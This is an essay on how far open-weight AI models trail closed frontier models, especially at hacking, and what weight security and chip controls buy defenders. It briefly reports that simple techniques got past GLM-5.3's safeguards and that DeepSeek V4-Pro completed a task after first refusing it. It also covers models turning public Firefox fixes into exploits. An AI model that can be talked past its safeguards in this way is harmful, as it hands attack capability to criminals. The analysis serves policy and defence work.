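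Real projects take varying amounts of time. If the rival tries both routes at once and each has a constant chance of succeeding, as in Commey's model, routes that average four and twelve months on their own give an average wait of three months. The wait is shorter than four months because the unaided team sometimes finishes first.

### How long followers have taken

Open-weight models provide the best public evidence, because anyone can test them and their release dates are public. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka measured the time from when a publicly available closed model first scored as well to when the open-weight model's weights became public.

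Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. Its score of 337 matched a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By the same calculation, the lag was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model.

Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind as of December 3. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, even if the existing model gets no worse. People waited 64 days for a downloadable model as good as Fable 5.1, and none yet matches Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368.

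Other general measures give slightly longer lags. Epoch AI used its own index of many tests and found an average lag of four months from January to May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

Extending these trends is risky. In June, Dborin's *Prediction* gave December 3, 2026 as the date an open model would reach the frontier. On that day, Raschka found the best open model three months behind the frontier.

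The lag seems longer for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short tasks, ranging from those suited to a beginner with a technical background to those that usually require an expert with over ten years' experience. It also tested them in simulated company networks. A complete attack on one network takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

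AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a Claude model released four months earlier on short cyber tasks, but only one released almost seven months earlier in simulated networks. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so this doesn't mean the gap grew again over the summer.

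Someone who wants to run a model on a personal computer has to wait longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match leading models within a year. That finding is more than a year old, so the delay could be different now.

### What the measured lags leave out

These measurements start when a closed model becomes available to the public, but a thief could steal it before then. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in August. The measured lag is four months, but a thief who copied the weights in January would have been seven months ahead of anyone relying on the open-weight model. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

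The followers also have unreleased models. A Chinese laboratory could use a model for months before publishing its weights, and a government could get access to it during that time. The public lag is therefore a better measure of when a criminal can download a capability than of when a large state first has it.

Popular tests may also understate how far behind open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) compares results on nine public tests and eight whose questions are at least partly private. Open models were about four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the others. One likely explanation is that developers of open models train on public test questions or very similar tasks.

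Some of that difference may come from how the models are tested. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions private, and the hosted versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the originals. Two of the private tests may also favour closed models, because the questions pass through the systems of the companies that make those models. The estimate of eight to ten months is therefore less certain than it looks, but the true lag on unfamiliar work is probably longer than Raschka's three months.

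These lags already include the effect of distillation, because any time that followers saved by training on American models' answers made their releases earlier. The same is true of any time saved through published methods, experienced staff and leaked secrets. In the simple model, the measured lag is therefore closer to R than to U.

So the lag could also grow if distillation gets harder. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a follower get close to leading models' broad abilities with several times less compute. If the defences Anthropic announced in October work as well as it says, later measurements should show followers taking longer to catch up, unless they find another way to save compute.

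### Which rivals the delay holds back

Individuals and criminal groups usually lack the weights of leading closed models, as well as the know-how and compute to train their own. Without a published model, they would have to steal the weights, buy them from a thief, or get round the safeguards on a hosted model. Weight controls therefore matter most against these groups, but the controls have to cover every company with a comparable model. Once one company publishes the weights of such a model, the delay ends for everyone who can run it.

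Open-weight models can be cheap to run. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far. Criminals can pay a hosting company to run a model, so they don't need to own dozens of chips. Epoch AI's finding suggests that those who insist on using their own computer would face a delay of up to a year.

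Safeguards on published models add little to the delay. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, but AISI found a similar weakness in DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a task and then did it when asked again.

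Capabilities vary more among companies and medium-sized states. Many can adapt and run an open-weight model, and some can train one. According to Mozilla, a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and code. But Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* predicts that most governments, universities and start-ups will never have the resources to build a leading model from scratch.

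For most of this group, compute is the first obstacle, and a leaked training method wouldn't remove it. A state with good spies and a few hundred chips could gain years by stealing a leading model. Guarding the weights is especially valuable against a state like that, at least until someone publishes an equally good model. A rich company that has already bought the chips, by contrast, mainly lacks know-how, and it can hire people who have it, as Meta did when it recruited researchers from OpenAI.

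China has strong laboratories and makes its own chips, although not enough of the best ones. It has much of the know-how and can train models that are within months of the leading ones. Its main shortage seems to be compute. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as China's MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

A stolen model would save China the months its laboratories need to catch up, and it might help them with research. If China could steal every new model, it would stay almost level with the leaders, whereas secure weights would leave it a few months behind each time.

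The delay also depends on whether the security works, and the reviews reported in December suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic can't yet count on stopping a capable state. If security prevents only half of the thefts that would otherwise succeed, a possible delay of four months becomes two months on average. The companies' current security may therefore provide the least delay against the state that most worries American officials.

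### What defenders did with five months

The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview is the closest thing to a test of what a delay is worth. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) says that Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026 but didn't put it on sale. Anthropic gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. These defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

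Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was one of the organisations with access. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. That is roughly 14 times its earlier monthly rate. The new model accounts for only part of the increase, since Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says the team had also become much better at directing such models and filtering out false alarms.

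Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access first. Fasano and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is good at building complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) without human help. The defenders' head start had lasted a little under five months.

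Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that open-weight models had already closed the gap. That week the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had warned organisations to prepare for faster attacks.

Tests that summer suggest Uren's judgment was premature. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that American and British testers tried Kimi K3 on 41 tasks in July. It never achieved the most serious kind of attack, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The strongest closed models, without their safeguards, achieved it on an average of 20 tasks.

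So there was a delay, and defenders used it. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively." But Mozilla is a software company with a large security team and an early copy of the tool, so it should be among the first to benefit. Finding 10,000 flaws also doesn't fix them, and a fix protects only the people who install it.

### Repairs that reach users too late

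The patch gap is the time between a developer publishing a fix and users receiving it. Anyone can read the new code in open-source software such as Firefox, but using it to work out what was wrong with the old version used to take scarce expertise. Mythos Preview built working exploits from eight of the 18 recent Firefox fixes that Anthropic gave it.

By autumn an open-weight model could do something similar. Ament, Edelman, Barry and their colleagues at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped (*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026). The model built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26.

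Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took between 12 and 48 hours. A small criminal group could therefore afford the method, although the team spent more than $100,000 on the whole project, including building a realistic test environment. A similar effort against Google's Chrome browser failed.

Firefox now ships updates every week. If Mozilla is equally likely to publish a repair at any time in the week before the repair ships, about 71 per cent of repairs (five days out of seven) are public for more than two days before users can install them. GLM-5.3 needed two days. Users who install updates late are exposed for longer.

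Repairs that defenders make during a head start can therefore help attackers, even those with a weaker model than the one that found the flaws. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship and getting them to users faster. The jyn.dev blog post *a year to fix security* likewise argues that AI has made finding and fixing flaws quick, and that the hard part is getting the fixes installed.

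Patching known flaws faster can't prevent every attack. The attacks on the newest versions of Firefox also relied on a second flaw that Mozilla hadn't known about, which it fixed on October 27 after the researchers reported it. Even with a head start of months using Mythos, Mozilla had not found every serious flaw in Firefox, one of the best-defended browsers.

### Defenders who were left out

A delay can also hurt defenders who aren't on the developer's list. In an August news report, Baptista and Chen describe Z.ai's argument that advanced security tools should be available to open-source programmers and smaller security teams, not only to those chosen by a few closed-model companies. Z.ai had a product to promote, but the complaint is reasonable. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may need help more than a large company. The June order that briefly barred foreigners from using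 Mythos also shut out defenders.

Defenders lose less by not having Mythos if they have other good tools. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, and that the security firm Aisle claimed to beat it in several tests. But if other tools are nearly as good, withholding Mythos from attackers also achieves less.

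On balance, the Mythos delay looks worthwhile, because many defenders could use the model to make repairs while attackers had to wait for it. Keeping the model from everyone would have delayed attackers without producing those repairs. Giving more small projects access would probably have led to more repairs, but each new user might misuse the model or lose control of an account.

Defenders can also get a new head start with each model. If they get it some months before attackers have anything similar, they can look for the new kinds of flaw it reveals. AISI describes the lag as this kind of preparation time, but cautions that its results cover only cyberattacks. A lead of months may be worth much less against a threat that takes years to prepare for, such as a new disease.

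### How chip controls lengthen the delay

In the earlier example, a rival with leaked know-how needed four months to rebuild a model. Suppose the rival spends one of those months on preparation and three on the training run. If chip controls leave it with a third as many chips, the same run takes nine months and the rebuild takes ten. Guarding only the weights then delays the rival by ten months instead of four, even though the same know-how has leaked.

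Chip controls and weight controls make each other more useful. Chip controls are much less effective if the weights are easy to steal, because a thief needs far fewer chips to run a model than to train one.

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026), a comment from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, argues that chip controls alone will largely fail to slow China. Smugglers reportedly move chips through third countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and developers like DeepSeek learn to get more out of the chips they have. Chatham House concludes that "any single point of control will be circumvented."

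The paper recommends three layers of control. Governments would set compute thresholds for training powerful models, restrict who can send which queries to hosted models, and check who uses leading systems through cloud companies. A rival would find it harder to get round all three than any one of them. But countries would have to coordinate, or rivals would go where the rules were weakest.

Supporters of chip controls can accept much of this. Members of Congress are trying to curb smuggling with the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make companies verify that chips stay in authorised places. Chatham House acknowledges evidence that export controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources. Its objection is strongest against a government that relies on chip controls alone, and it applies equally to one that relies on guarding weights.

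Epoch AI points out that the leaders can copy better methods too. This is a good answer to the argument about efficiency, although Epoch AI was analysing competition between companies, not defending export controls. It thought the gap between American and Chinese AI was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and it quoted Tang Jie, who leads Z.ai, as saying the gap may be widening.

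That answer matters less for a rival that only wants what the leaders have today. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a rival with a third of the chips can wait a year and then train the same model in the original three months. Chip controls would have delayed it, but the delay would keep growing only if the controls kept tightening. Epoch AI is also less sure about the longer term, when China may make more of its own advanced chips.

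Just Security similarly accepts that export controls may buy time but doubts they can determine which country leads in AI. It warns that restricting American open-weight models would push users towards Chinese ones, which made up 41 per cent of downloads over the past year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

Those Chinese releases also limit how much time the two controls can buy together. Chip controls may make Moonshot or Z.ai take longer to train its next model. But once either company publishes the weights, a criminal group doesn't need the chips to train a model or the skill to steal one. A licensing decision in Beijing could matter more to that group than the security of any American company's servers.
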